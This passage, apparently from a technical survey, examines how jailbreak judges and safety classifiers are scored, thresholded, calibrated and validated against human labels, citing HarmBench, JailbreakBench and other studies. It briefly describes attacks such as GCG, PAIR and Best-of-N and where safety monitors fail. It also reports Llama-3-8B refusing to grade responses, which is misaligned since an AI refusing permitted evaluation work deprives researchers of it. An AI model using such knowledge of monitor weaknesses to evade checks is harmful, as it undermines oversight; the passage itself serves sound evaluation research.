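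In many studies, the difference between two models matters more than the absolute rate. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, a statistic from diagnostic testing called Youden's J. Here J is 0.85 at the lower threshold and 0.78 at the higher one, so a true gap of 10 percentage points is measured as 8.5 or 7.8 points. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold, and the judge, with the highest J. J can be calculated from labels alone, so it also works for text verdicts.

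By that rule, 0.5 is the better threshold here, but it doesn't account for noise. Suppose two models have true rates of 10% and 13%, and the judge scores 1,000 independent responses from each. At 0.5, the expected gap between their measured rates is 2.6 points, with a standard error of 1.8. At 0.9, the expected gap falls to 2.3 points, but fewer false alarms reduce the standard error to 1.4, so the higher threshold is more likely to detect the difference.

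The same thing happens in Collot and colleagues' own data. They compare two judges on 1,000 labelled responses, of which 8.3% violate a safety policy. Judge A has a recall of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and Judge B has 0.57 and 0.92. Judge A has a higher J (0.61 against 0.49) but lower precision (0.32 against 0.41). It flags 19.6% of the responses, while Judge B flags 11.6%, which is much closer to the true rate. With noise included, the two judges are almost equally good at detecting a small difference between models with violation rates near 8.3%.

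Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated comparisons, in which balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity, which always ranks judges the same way as J) picked the best judge for ranking models 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. They drew the judges' true- and false-positive rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many of the simulated judges were very poor. The advantage may be smaller when choosing between two decent judges. J is a reasonable default for comparing models but a poor guide for publishing an absolute ASR.

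### Setting the threshold from the cost of errors

An evaluator who knows how bad each kind of error is can derive a threshold. Elkan (2001) gives the general result in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and Ling and Sheng (2008) present the derivation more simply in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*.

Let c_FP be the cost of counting a harmless response as a success and c_FN the cost of missing a harmful one. Correct labels cost nothing. If the probability that a response is harmful is s, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − s) · c_FP, and passing it has an expected cost of s · c_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when

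(1 − s) · c_FP ≤ s · c_FN

which rearranges to

s ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

The right threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. A developer checking a model before release might consider a missed jailbreak nine times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. A researcher who wants to claim a new attack works might consider a false alarm four times as bad as a missed jailbreak, which gives 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. A greedy verdict is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5, which is right only if both errors are equally bad.

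The costs need to be measured from the same baseline. Suppose the developer pays $2 to have a person check each flagged response and values a missed jailbreak at $20. Catching a jailbreak also costs $2, so the net cost of missing one is $18, and the threshold for flagging a response is 2 / (2 + 18) = 0.1. Elkan found inconsistent baselines in a well-known credit dataset, whose cost table assigned different costs to refusing a loan depending on whether the applicant would have repaid it, even though the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

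The derivation treats the harm score as a real probability, so it fails if the judge is badly calibrated. If both kinds of error count equally, the formula gives the invented judge from the last example a threshold of 0.5, which produces 95 wrong labels, while a threshold of 0.9 produces 38. The judge scored 87 responses between the two thresholds, and 15 of them (17%) are harmful. With a calibrated judge, more than half would be. This judge is overconfident that the responses are harmful, so the formula sets the threshold too low.

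An evaluator with a human-labelled sample can choose a threshold by trying each possible one on the sample and keeping the one with the lowest total error, weighted by how serious each kind of error is. Ling and Sheng point out that this only requires the judge to rank responses accurately. The evaluator should then measure the judge's error rates on different labelled responses, because the threshold was chosen to fit the first sample and will look better there than it really is.

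If the relative weights of the two errors are unknown, Ling and Sheng mention the option of setting them in inverse proportion to the size of each class. With 10% of responses harmful, a miss then counts nine times as much as a false alarm, and the threshold for a calibrated judge is 0.1, which also maximises J. Using this threshold commits the evaluator to a strong view about which error is worse, even though it sounds neutral.

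Even with perfect calibration, the threshold that minimises wrong labels can give a useless ASR. Suppose a calibrated judge gives 500 responses a score of 0.2 and another 500 a score of 0, so about 100 responses are harmful. If both kinds of error count equally, the threshold is 0.5, so the judge flags nothing and the ASR is 0%. This gets about 100 labels wrong, while flagging the first 500 responses would get about 400 wrong. The average score is 0.1, which matches the true rate. Collot and colleagues mention averaging scores as a less common way to estimate a rate. It requires calibrated scores but no threshold, and it seems the natural choice for an evaluator who has such scores and needs only the overall rate.

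### Recalibration moves thresholds, not the ROC curve

Recalibration adjusts a judge's scores to match observed frequencies. Temperature scaling, one common method, divides the logits by a constant T, which the evaluator chooses using labelled examples. When the judge has two possible answers, the evaluator subtracts the "safe" logit from the "harmful" logit, divides the difference by T, and applies the logistic function to get the new harm score. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) apply temperature scaling to safety classifiers in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*.

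With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, because the gap falls from 2.2 to 1.1. A threshold of 0.75 on the new scores flags the same responses as a threshold of 0.9 on the old ones. Any strictly increasing transformation keeps the responses in the same order, so every operating point can still be reached with a new threshold, and neither the ROC curve nor the AUROC changes. Temperature scaling also keeps a gap of 0 at 0, so it never changes a greedy verdict.

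Some recalibration methods add a constant to the gap instead, which does change verdicts at 0.5. In contextual calibration, the evaluator shows the judge an input without content and treats any preference for one answer as bias. Liu and colleagues used a single space as this input. One of the HarmBench classifiers gave "safe" a probability of 98.8% when both the request and the response were blank. Correcting for this adds about 4.4 to the gap, so a response that scored 0.012 now scores 0.5. The ROC curve doesn't change, but an evaluator who kept the threshold at 0.5 could report a far higher ASR. The case for such a large correction is doubtful, since a blank response really is safe.

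A change in the share of harmful responses also shifts the gap by a constant. Elkan derives how a probability should change when the classes become more or less common but the examples within each class stay the same. The evaluator converts the score to odds, multiplies by the new overall odds of harm and divides by the old ones. For a judge calibrated on a sample in which half the responses were harmful, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If only 10% of responses to a new attack are harmful, those odds fall to 4 to 9, and the score should be corrected to 0.31. A judge can therefore lose its calibration between two attacks without becoming worse at ranking responses.

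Two judges with similar AUROCs can still perform differently at the threshold an evaluator uses, because AUROC summarises the whole ranking. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a fixed share of errors, AUROC is a linear function of the recall averaged over all review budgets, from checking nothing to checking everything. A budget of 80% therefore counts as much as one of 5%. For one of their models on school maths problems, the AUROCs of the probe and the plain probability score were too close to establish a difference, yet at a 5% budget the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. Evaluators choosing between jailbreak judges should compare not only AUROCs but also true-positive rates at the false-positive rate they can tolerate.

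### A score with few values offers few thresholds

A threshold can't separate responses with the same score. A judge that only writes 0.2, 0.8 or 0.9 has at most three useful settings, one of which flags everything. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) tested nine models on three yes/no tasks, none about jailbreaks. The models' written confidence took between 1 and 13 distinct levels, with a median of 6, and typically 58% of cases shared the most common level. The study counted a 90% confident "yes" and a 90% confident "no" as the same level. A jailbreak judge's threshold would separate them, so it could have up to twice as many settings, which is still not many.

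Recalibration can't separate tied responses, since it gives them the same new score. Asking for more digits doesn't seem to help either. When Sun and colleagues asked for three decimals, the ranking got worse in all six combinations of model and dataset they tried.

Log-probabilities offer many more values, but for two models, Sun and colleagues found that 65% to 94% of the resulting confidence scores were above 0.99, so many were identical at four decimals. Temperature scaling spread the scores out. On GPT-4o mini, it raised the share of cases that the system could decide automatically with at most 5% errors from 0–5% to 63–75%. Scaling didn't change the ranking, but the system could only place thresholds about 0.005 apart, and scaling separated the bunched scores enough for thresholds to fall between them. An evaluator who stores exact scores and can set any threshold would gain nothing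 from scaling.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) avoids the bunching of probabilities near 0 and 1 by setting thresholds on the log-odds. Its judges decide whether a conversation supports a note that an AI agent is about to save to its memory. When Liu and Zhao recovered exact probabilities for a sample of Gemma's verdicts, the rejected answer had a median probability of about 1 in 10 billion. The chosen answer's probability is then indistinguishable from 1 at ordinary precision, but its log-odds are about 23, and a more doubtful verdict might have log-odds of 15.

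Log-odds don't make every judge tunable, though. Liu and Zhao concluded that Gemma's and Llama's scores were too close to all-or-nothing for a tuned threshold, so they used those judges' greedy verdicts. Qwen gave enough intermediate scores to tune a threshold, but running the same inputs twice changed its log-odds by a median of 0.2 to 0.5, so a threshold set more finely than that would partly separate responses by noise.

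Qwen also shows how little a threshold can do for a judge that ranks poorly. Its greedy verdict accepted 96% to 99% of the unsupported notes. With thresholds tuned on labelled conversations, it accepted 77% to 85% of them, depending on the method, and about 90% of the valid notes. Its performance at each of these operating points is close to guessing, and no other threshold would make it a good judge. We need responses labelled by people, not just algebra, to find out whether a jailbreak judge has the same problem and whether its score of 0.8 means an 80% probability.

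## Judges tested against human yes-or-no labels

To check a jailbreak judge, evaluators usually have people label a sample of responses, run the judge on the same sample and count how often its labels match the human ones. Agreement depends heavily on which responses are sampled. The HarmBench classifier matched the human labels on 93% of responses in its developers' test, but on only 45% in one part of a later test.

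### Two validations from 2024

Mazeika and colleagues had people label about 600 responses. Their classifier agreed with the human majority on 93.2% of them, GPT-4 with a grading prompt on 88.4%, and a search for refusal phrases on 69.9%.

The sample gave the classifier an advantage. Mazeika and colleagues used the classifier's labels to choose the responses, taking some it had flagged and some it had passed. They trained it over 15 rounds and saw its accuracy on this sample rise throughout. The training labels came from GPT-4, not from people, but the researchers had tuned GPT-4's prompts on the same sample.

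The classifier did worse in *JailbreakBench* (2024), which used 200 jailbreak responses labelled by three experts and 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. It agreed with the reference labels on 78.3% of the 300 and flagged 26.8% of the harmless responses, including many of the lookalikes. The plain verdicts of GPT-4, a closed model, matched the labels 90.3% of the time, and those of Llama-3-70B, an open model with a custom prompt, 90.7%. The original Llama Guard flagged the smallest share of harmless responses (9.0%) but missed 60.9% of the harmful ones. Either a threshold that is too high or poor ranking could produce this pattern.

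### One classifier and three small prompted judges

Gao compared the HarmBench classifier with three small open models prompted as judges, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3.5-mini. Gao used 596 responses from the HarmBench validation set. Three people had labelled each response. For the prompted models, Gao took the first token they wrote as the verdict.

Gao reports precision, recall and accuracy, but not the attack success rate (ASR) that each judge would have produced, which we can calculate from the published figures. Qwen2.5-7B correctly flagged 47 responses with a recall of 0.174, so there were 47 / 0.174 ≈ 270 harmful responses. Its precision was 0.940, so it flagged 47 / 0.940 = 50 responses in total. That is 50 of 596 responses, an ASR of about 8%. We calculated the last three columns of the table this way.

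| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Harmful flagged (of 270) | Harmless flagged (of 326) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.901 | 263 | 52 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 175 | 41 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.621 | 47 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.571 | 16 | 2 | 3% |
| Human majority | – | – | – | 270 | 0 | 45% |

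The ASR for the same responses would range from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-3B, which gave the lowest figure, was right 57% of the time, only two percentage points more than a judge that always answered "No".

The classifier came closest to the human rate, but its developers had used this same sample to build it. The sample also contains far more harmful responses than a test of a well-defended model would. If only 10% of responses had been harmful and the classifier's error rates had stayed the same, the ASR based on its verdicts would have been about 24%.

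Gao's copy of the classifier also made more mistakes than the original, about 59 compared with the 41 Mazeika and colleagues counted. Gao had compressed the model to 4-bit precision to fit it on a free GPU, but its labels matched the original's on 98.7% of responses, so compression can explain at most eight of the extra errors. The two studies may not have used exactly the same human labels.

Gao recommends scoring with a dedicated classifier rather than a prompted judge. That is reasonable advice for choosing among these four judges, but the test included no closed judge. Open weights also make a judge easier to attack.

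### Threshold, prompt or poor ranking

Gao computed harm scores for all four judges but used them only for attacks on the judges. The comparison with human labels therefore covers only one threshold per judge, so it can't establish why Qwen2.5-7B missed 83% of the harmful responses.

The low recall may be due to a threshold that was too high. If most harmful responses scored around 0.3 and most harmless ones around 0.01, lowering the threshold to 0.1 would fix the problem. Alternatively, the judge may be unable to tell the two groups apart, in which case a lower threshold would add false positives about as fast as it found harmful responses. The prompt may also have contributed, since Gao didn't tune it and acknowledges that its wording could explain part of the low recall.

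A ROC curve would show which of the first two explanations is right. The published result for Qwen2.5-7B is one point near the lower left corner, with a true-positive rate of 17% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If the curve climbs steeply from there, for example to a true-positive rate of 85% at a false-positive rate of 10%, then the threshold caused the low true-positive rate. If the curve bends towards the diagonal, the judge ranks responses poorly.

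Testing the prompt requires a second curve from the same judge with the prompt reworded. If the new curve is higher, the new wording has improved the ranking, but if the two curves coincide, it has only moved the operating point. Neither test needs new human labels.

Even without the scores, the verdict counts put limits on each judge's AUROC. A harmful response that got a "No" always scores below a harmless one that got a "Yes". For Qwen2.5-7B, that applies to 223 × 3 = 669 of the 88,020 possible pairs, less than 1%. If the judge ranked all the remaining pairs correctly, its AUROC would be 0.99. If it ranked responses with the same verdict at random, its AUROC would be 0.58.

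| Judge | AUROC if order within each verdict is random | AUROC if order within each verdict is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.99 |

The classifier certainly ranks responses well on this sample, and Phi-3.5-mini does at least fairly well. The two Qwen judges' rankings could be close to random or close to perfect. Gao's results are good evidence against using their default verdicts, but not against using their scores.

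Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, tested three newer small judges on HarmBench responses. These are apparently the same responses, since 270 are harmful and 326 are harmless. The researchers asked each judge whether the response complied with the request and allowed only "yes" or "no". They then used the same models in a longer procedure. The model first reconstructs the request from the response alone. In a separate call, it writes five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. It then compares its reconstruction with each decoy and picks whichever asks for the same thing as the original, or neither. The response counts as a jailbreak if the reconstruction wins at least three of the five comparisons.

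| Model | Recall, one word | False-positive rate, one word | Recall, reconstruction | False-positive rate, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.014 | 1% | 0.637 | 9% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.032 | 2% | 0.386 | 5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.585 | 18% | 0.711 | 7% |

Two of these judges almost never returned "yes", even though their prompt differed from Gao's, so Gao's wording is probably not the only cause of low recall in small models. A model with low recall may still be able to detect harmful answers. Qwen 3.5 9B identified 1% of the harmful responses with a one-word verdict and 64% by reconstruction.

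For Gemma, recall rose while the false-positive rate fell. A lower threshold could not have achieved this, because lowering a threshold never reduces the number of false positives. The extra steps made the model better at separating the two groups. For the other two models, both rates rose, so a lower threshold on the one-word score might have achieved some of the same gain. Davis and colleagues didn't report log-probabilities, so we can't tell how much.

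A prompted judge can also fail by refusing to grade. In *JailbreakBench*, Llama-3-8B often refused to act as a judge even with a custom prompt. If a script counts these refusals as failed attacks, the judge appears to have low recall.

### Larger and closed judges

Other studies have tested larger judges, including closed ones, but they report less detail. For *DoubtProbe* (2026), three experts labelled 50 responses from each type of attack. *DoubtProbe* compared their majority vote with the judgments of several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5. GPT-4o agreed with the majority vote most often, at 98.3%, close to the 99.1% agreement among the experts.

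That is much better than any result in Gao's table, and the judge returned only text. But agreement is a weak measure if most responses are obvious refusals, and the best of several judges compared on one sample will look slightly better on that sample than on new data. The figure still shows that a text verdict can be accurate when the judge is capable and the sample isn't too hard.

The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives both error rates for its automated judge, which combines three evaluators. On 600 human-labelled responses, the judge agreed with people 89.0% of the time. It flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of jailbreaks. These figures imply that about 41% of the responses were harmful and that the judge would have reported an attack success rate of about 33%.

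The judge's miss rate also varied by subject, from 11.4% of jailbreaks in cybersecurity to 33% in biology, so a model can look safer in biology than in cybersecurity when it isn't. A lower threshold for biology might even out the miss rates, but that requires a judge that outputs a score.

### Judges close to chance

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that judges pass their validation tests but fail on the output of real attacks, because each attack and target model produces text unlike the text in those tests. If judges rank such responses almost at random, having a probability score doesn't help much.

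The study ran 100 harmful requests from HarmBench against four open models (Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen-3-32B), sending each request directly and also using four attacks. GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to the request, and GCG-REINFORCE adds feedback from a judge to that search. PAIR has a second model repeatedly rewrite the request. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, with random changes to the characters.

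People rated 6,642 responses from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. As in HarmBench, an attempt to comply counted as harmful even if the answer wouldn't work. The team rated 2,370 responses, and annotators on the platform Labelbox rated the rest. In a check of 90 assignments, the team agreed with the harmful-or-harmless label 95% of the time.

For the main test, Schwinn and colleagues selected 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for each pair of model and attack, so a judge that guessed at random would be right half the time. They tested four judges: the HarmBench classifier, LlamaGuard-3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time on those to Gemma 27B.

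No threshold worked well for JailJudge on responses from Llama-3.1-8B, where its AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG. The other judges' ROC curves also often ran close to the diagonal, though responses from Qwen-3-32B tended to be easier to judge. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem, because on several requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 88.3% accuracy that Mu measured for the same HarmBench classifier on 400 human-labelled responses. Those responses also came from real attacks, including GCG and PAIR, and partial successes also counted as harmful, so attacks alone can't explain the drop. How Schwinn and colleagues chose their responses probably explains much of it.

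### The missing easy cases

Schwinn and colleagues first scored each response with another judge, the fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, and had people label only the responses that scored above 0.5. This saved money, since most attack attempts end in an obvious refusal, but it removed most of the cases that are easy for judges to classify.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, of which 80 are harmful, 120 look compliant but are harmless, and 800 are plain refusals. A judge always scores the refusals lowest but can't distinguish the other two groups at all. It ranks a harmful response above a refusal every time and above a compliant-looking one half the time, so its AUROC is

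(800 × 1 + 120 × 0.5) / 920 ≈ 0.93

If a filter removes the 800 refusals first, the same judge's AUROC is 0.5. Conversely, if plain refusals made up 90% of harmless responses and JailJudge always ranked them below harmful responses, an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.64 on the filtered sample would correspond to about 0.95 to 0.96 on all responses.

The invented judge still isn't good. With a threshold that separates refusals from everything else, it gives an ASR of 20% when the true rate is 8%. A judge can get a high AUROC on unfiltered responses just by detecting refusals, and the filtered sample exposes this. The result from Schwinn and colleagues is best read as a measure of how judges handle responses that another judge has already marked, rightly or wrongly, as successful attacks. It doesn't show that judges do no better than chance across all the responses an attack produces.

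Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors often order a biopsy only for men whose PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they have little information about cancer in men below it, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, if researchers leave out the unchecked patients, the test's sensitivity looks too high and its specificity too low.

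In the jailbreak study, people checked only responses selected with StrongREJECT, which wasn't one of the four judges under test. This selection biases the results more if StrongREJECT's errors are related to the judges' errors, and Schwinn and colleagues found that judges tend to fail on the same responses. When three of the judges were all wrong, the accuracy of the fourth could fall as low as 17%. The selection probably made the judges' specificity look worse than it is on all responses, and it may have hidden some of their misses.

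The filter can also distort comparisons between judges. A judge that makes the same mistakes as StrongREJECT will look especially bad, because the sample keeps their shared false positives and drops the refusals that both get right. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* describes a related problem in medicine, where a biased choice of whom to check can lead researchers to prefer the wrong screening test.

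To measure the effect, the team could label a random sample of the responses that StrongREJECT passed and weight them by how common such responses are. Without these labels, the number of harmful responses the filter missed is unknown. The sample would need to be fairly large, because the corrections usually used in medicine become unreliable when there are few false negatives.

### What survives the filter

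Schwinn and colleagues report 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. But 1,437 of the 6,642 responses is 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. It is probably the percentages, since they also report fewer responses at more harmful ratings.

If so, people labelled only about 22% of StrongREJECT's flagged responses as harmful. The filter doesn't undermine this finding, because precision depends only on flagged responses, which are the ones people labelled. The percentage may vary with the mix of attacks and models in the sample, but it is much more reliable than the AUROCs.

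Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false positives by multiplying each attack's success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision on that attack. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before the correction and the lowest after it. Even a judge that recognises nearly all refusals can badly overstate Best-of-N's ASR, because its false positives add up over as many as 10,000 attempts per request.

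Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged response had a 22% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was harmful would be 71% for five responses and 92% for ten. But a judge that misclassifies one response to a request may misclassify the next for the same reason, so the real chance would rise more slowly.

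They also offer an easier benchmark of 41 requests, on which the judges averaged 70% accuracy. They chose these requests because the judges had done best on them, so some of the improvement is probably luck and won't carry over to new responses.

### Non-refusals without a judge's filter

One of Mu's two datasets helps separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of filtering with a judge, because it contains no explicit refusals. It has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of attack, and human annotators labeled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. Mu ran the prompted methods on the same open model, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen modified to refuse less, so that the judge wouldn't refuse to grade. The counts in this table follow from Mu's published accuracy, F1 and precision.

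| Judging method | Successes found (of 73) | Failures flagged (of 257) | Balanced accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 94% | 23% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 65 | 15 | 92% | 24% |
| JailbreakBench prompt | 55 | 30 | 82% | 26% |
| Human labels | 73 | 0 | – | 22% |

A judge that guesses at random has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as its accuracy would be in the balanced sample of Schwinn and colleagues. Even the simplest of these methods, a single yes-or-no question, reaches 82%, so removing refusals does not by itself reduce every judge to chance accuracy.

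Mu's sample may contain many easily spotted failures, such as off-topic answers, that the StrongREJECT filter would tend to remove. The judge was also newer and larger than most of those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, and every response came from one target model. Nobody has yet run the same judge on both samples, so the filter and the quality of the judges could each account for part of the gap.

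## How well calibrated the open judges are

The softmax function does not guarantee that a judge's harm scores are calibrated. An evaluator who wants to set a threshold based on how serious each type of error is, or average the scores into an attack success rate (ASR), needs to know how miscalibrated the scores are.

### Expected calibration error

Most studies of safety classifiers report the expected calibration error (ECE), which compares how confident a judge is with how often it is right. Confidence here means the probability of the answer the judge chose, so harm scores of 0.9 and 0.1 both count as a confidence of 0.9. The evaluator sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and calculates

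ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m, N is the total, accuracy_m is the share of verdicts in the bin that are correct, and confidence_m is their average confidence. Suppose a judge labels 100 responses:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
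| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 60 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.078 |

The ECE is 0.138, but it depends on the choice of bins. With all 100 verdicts in one bin, the average confidence is 0.888 and the accuracy 0.81, so the ECE falls to 0.078, because the underconfidence in the lowest bin cancels some of the overconfidence in the others. Bins with few verdicts raise the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives ten verdicts with a confidence of 0.8, the confidence and accuracy in that bin will still differ by about 0.1 on average, by chance.

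The choice of bins matters less in a large sample. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models as content moderators on about 1,400 items. For every model, the ECE from equal-width bins was within 0.3 percentage points of the ECE from bins with equal numbers of items.

ECE also ignores ranking. If 80% of responses are harmless, a judge that always answers "No" with a confidence of 0.8 has an ECE of 0 but can't distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones. In a milder case from Hu's results, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, 12.7%, but missed 54% of harmful items. Its ECE on the harmful items alone was 31%.

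### Nine judges from 2023 and 2024

Liu and colleagues measured the ECE of nine open safety classifiers on twelve datasets, using 15 bins. Six of the classifiers can label either a user's prompt or a model's response. The two HarmBench classifiers and MD-Judge label only responses.

The table gives the ECE in percent for labelling responses. HarmBench-Llama is the Llama 2 classifier that Gao and others tested against human labels.

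| Judge | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | HarmBench | WildGuard data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 10.9 | 9.4 | 17.7 | 7.7 | 11.4 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 18.1 | 14.5 | 13.1 | 25.6 | 17.8 |
| WildGuard | 23.2 | 23.3 | 12.8 | 15.9 | 18.8 |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 18.6 | 25.6 | 18.0 | 15.2 | 19.4 |
| Llama Guard | 29.1 | 24.4 | 23.2 | 14.2 | 22.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 29.9 | 25.2 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
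| Llama Guard 3 | 32.3 | 25.3 | 27.2 | 11.1 | 24.0 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 18.1 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 29.3 | 26.1 |
| HarmBench-Llama | 24.9 | 19.4 | 15.1 | 52.5 | 28.0 |

HarmBench-Llama has the worst average mainly because of its 52.5% on WildGuard's data, probably because the two use different criteria. Its developers trained it to detect whether a response carries out the request, so a helpful answer to a harmless request counts as a "yes", while WildGuard labels the same answer "safe". Of the 1,725 requests in that dataset, 971 are harmless. Jailbreak evaluations use harmful requests, so the 15.1% on HarmBench responses is more relevant, although it may be too low because the developers used this sample to build the classifier.

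The open judges' scores cluster near 0 and 1. Most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on WildGuard's prompts had a confidence between 90% and 100%. Liu and colleagues describe these three judges and the HarmBench classifiers as overconfident, but not MD-Judge or the Aegis models.

Llama Guard 3 must also have been underconfident about some of the HarmBench responses. Its ECE was 27.2%, but its published error rates imply that it mislabelled about 21% of the responses. A judge that is overconfident in every bin can't have an ECE above its error rate, because confidence never exceeds 1. A correction that lowers every confidence would therefore worsen calibration on the responses it was already underconfident about.

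The request can also distort the score. When Liu and colleagues replaced the response with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after a safe request and 16% after an unsafe one. *Safety Reconstructed* found a similar effect by pairing the same safe response with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. The unsafe request raised the average harm score by 0.39 for Qwen3Guard, a newer classifier from Alibaba, and by 0.21 for Llama Guard 3. The increase was only 0.02 for NemoGuard and 0.01 for ShieldGemma, which have separate templates for judging prompts and responses. Nearly every request in a jailbreak test is harmful, so a judge with this weakness will give refusals harm scores that are too high.

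Jailbreak attacks made calibration much worse when the judges had to label the attack prompt, and six judges had ECEs between 35% and 69%. The effect was smaller when they labeled the response, which is what a jailbreak judge does. The HarmBench responses in the table came largely from attacks, but the judges received them with the original request. Replacing that request with the attack prompt raised the average ECE over the nine judges only from 19.8% to 20.3%. However, HarmBench-Llama's ECE rose from 15.1% to 27.1% and HarmBench-Mistral's from 13.1% to 19.8%, so evaluators should give those two the original request.

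### Carrying a threshold to another target model

Liu and colleagues also split the attack responses by the target model that wrote them. HarmBench-Llama's ECE was 6.4% on Qwen's responses, 16.0% on Vicuna's, 23.5% on Llama 2's and 26.7% on Koala's. Each group had only 33 to 69 responses, so chance probably accounts for some of the spread. But *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which had at least 785 human-labelled responses per target, also found that judges' accuracy varied with the target, so it is credible that a judge's reliability depends on which model it is judging.

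A low ECE on one target may only mean that its responses were easy to classify. In a further test on closed models, HarmBench-Llama had an ECE of 31.2% on responses from GPT-3.5 and 0.0% on those from GPT-4 and Claude 2. Liu and colleagues explain that the attacks mostly failed on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which gave clear refusals. The zeros wouldn't carry over to a stronger attack on the same models.

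Suppose an evaluator sets a judge's threshold at 0.8 using labelled responses from one target model, and at that threshold the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones. The next target adds long warnings and discusses the forbidden topic in general terms, so its harmless responses score higher and the judge flags 20% of them at the same threshold. If 2% of each target's responses are harmful and the judge still catches 90% of those, the measured ASR is 6.7% for the first target and 21.4% for the second, about three times as high even though the two are equally safe.

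A change in the share of harmful responses also harms calibration, but Elkan's odds formula can correct for it if the responses within each class are similar to before. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) separated the two causes for detectors that read a model's internal activations. Giving harmful and harmless cases equal weight in every dataset removed part of the calibration gap on one set of jailbreaks. The rest came from changes in the scores themselves, which adjusting for the share cannot fix.

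A threshold set on one dataset can flag far more harmless prompts on another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated dataset. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it was monitoring. The rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Calibrating on the same number of real-user prompts gave fewer false positives, so the small sample doesn't explain the excess. These detectors use a model's internals, not its responses, but a threshold on a response judge can fail in the same way.

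The error rates of text verdicts can change between targets just as much as those of probability scores, and a yes/no verdict gives the evaluator no threshold to adjust.

### Three ways to recalibrate

Liu and colleagues tested three corrections that leave the judge unchanged. All three work on log-probabilities, so they can't be applied to a judge that returns only text.

**Temperature scaling** needs labelled examples to choose the constant T that divides the logits. The evaluator tries different values of T and, for each one, computes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the rescaled probabilities, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct label. The evaluator then uses the T with the lowest NLL for all new responses. For example, if a judge has a confidence of 0.98 when its logit gap is 4 but is right only 88% of the time, it needs a T of 2, which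 halves the gap to 2 and lowers the confidence to 0.88.

**Contextual calibration** needs no labels. The evaluator divides the judge's odds of harm for each response by its odds for a blank input. The defensive version of Aegis-Guard gives a blank response a harm score of 0.706, or odds of 2.4 to 1. Calibration therefore lowers a score of 0.8 (4 to 1) to 0.62 (about 1.67 to 1).

**Batch calibration** replaces the blank input with a batch of real, unlabelled responses. The evaluator averages the judge's probabilities over the batch and divides each response's odds by the odds of that average. If the average harm score is 0.1, a response that scored 0.1 now scores 0.5.

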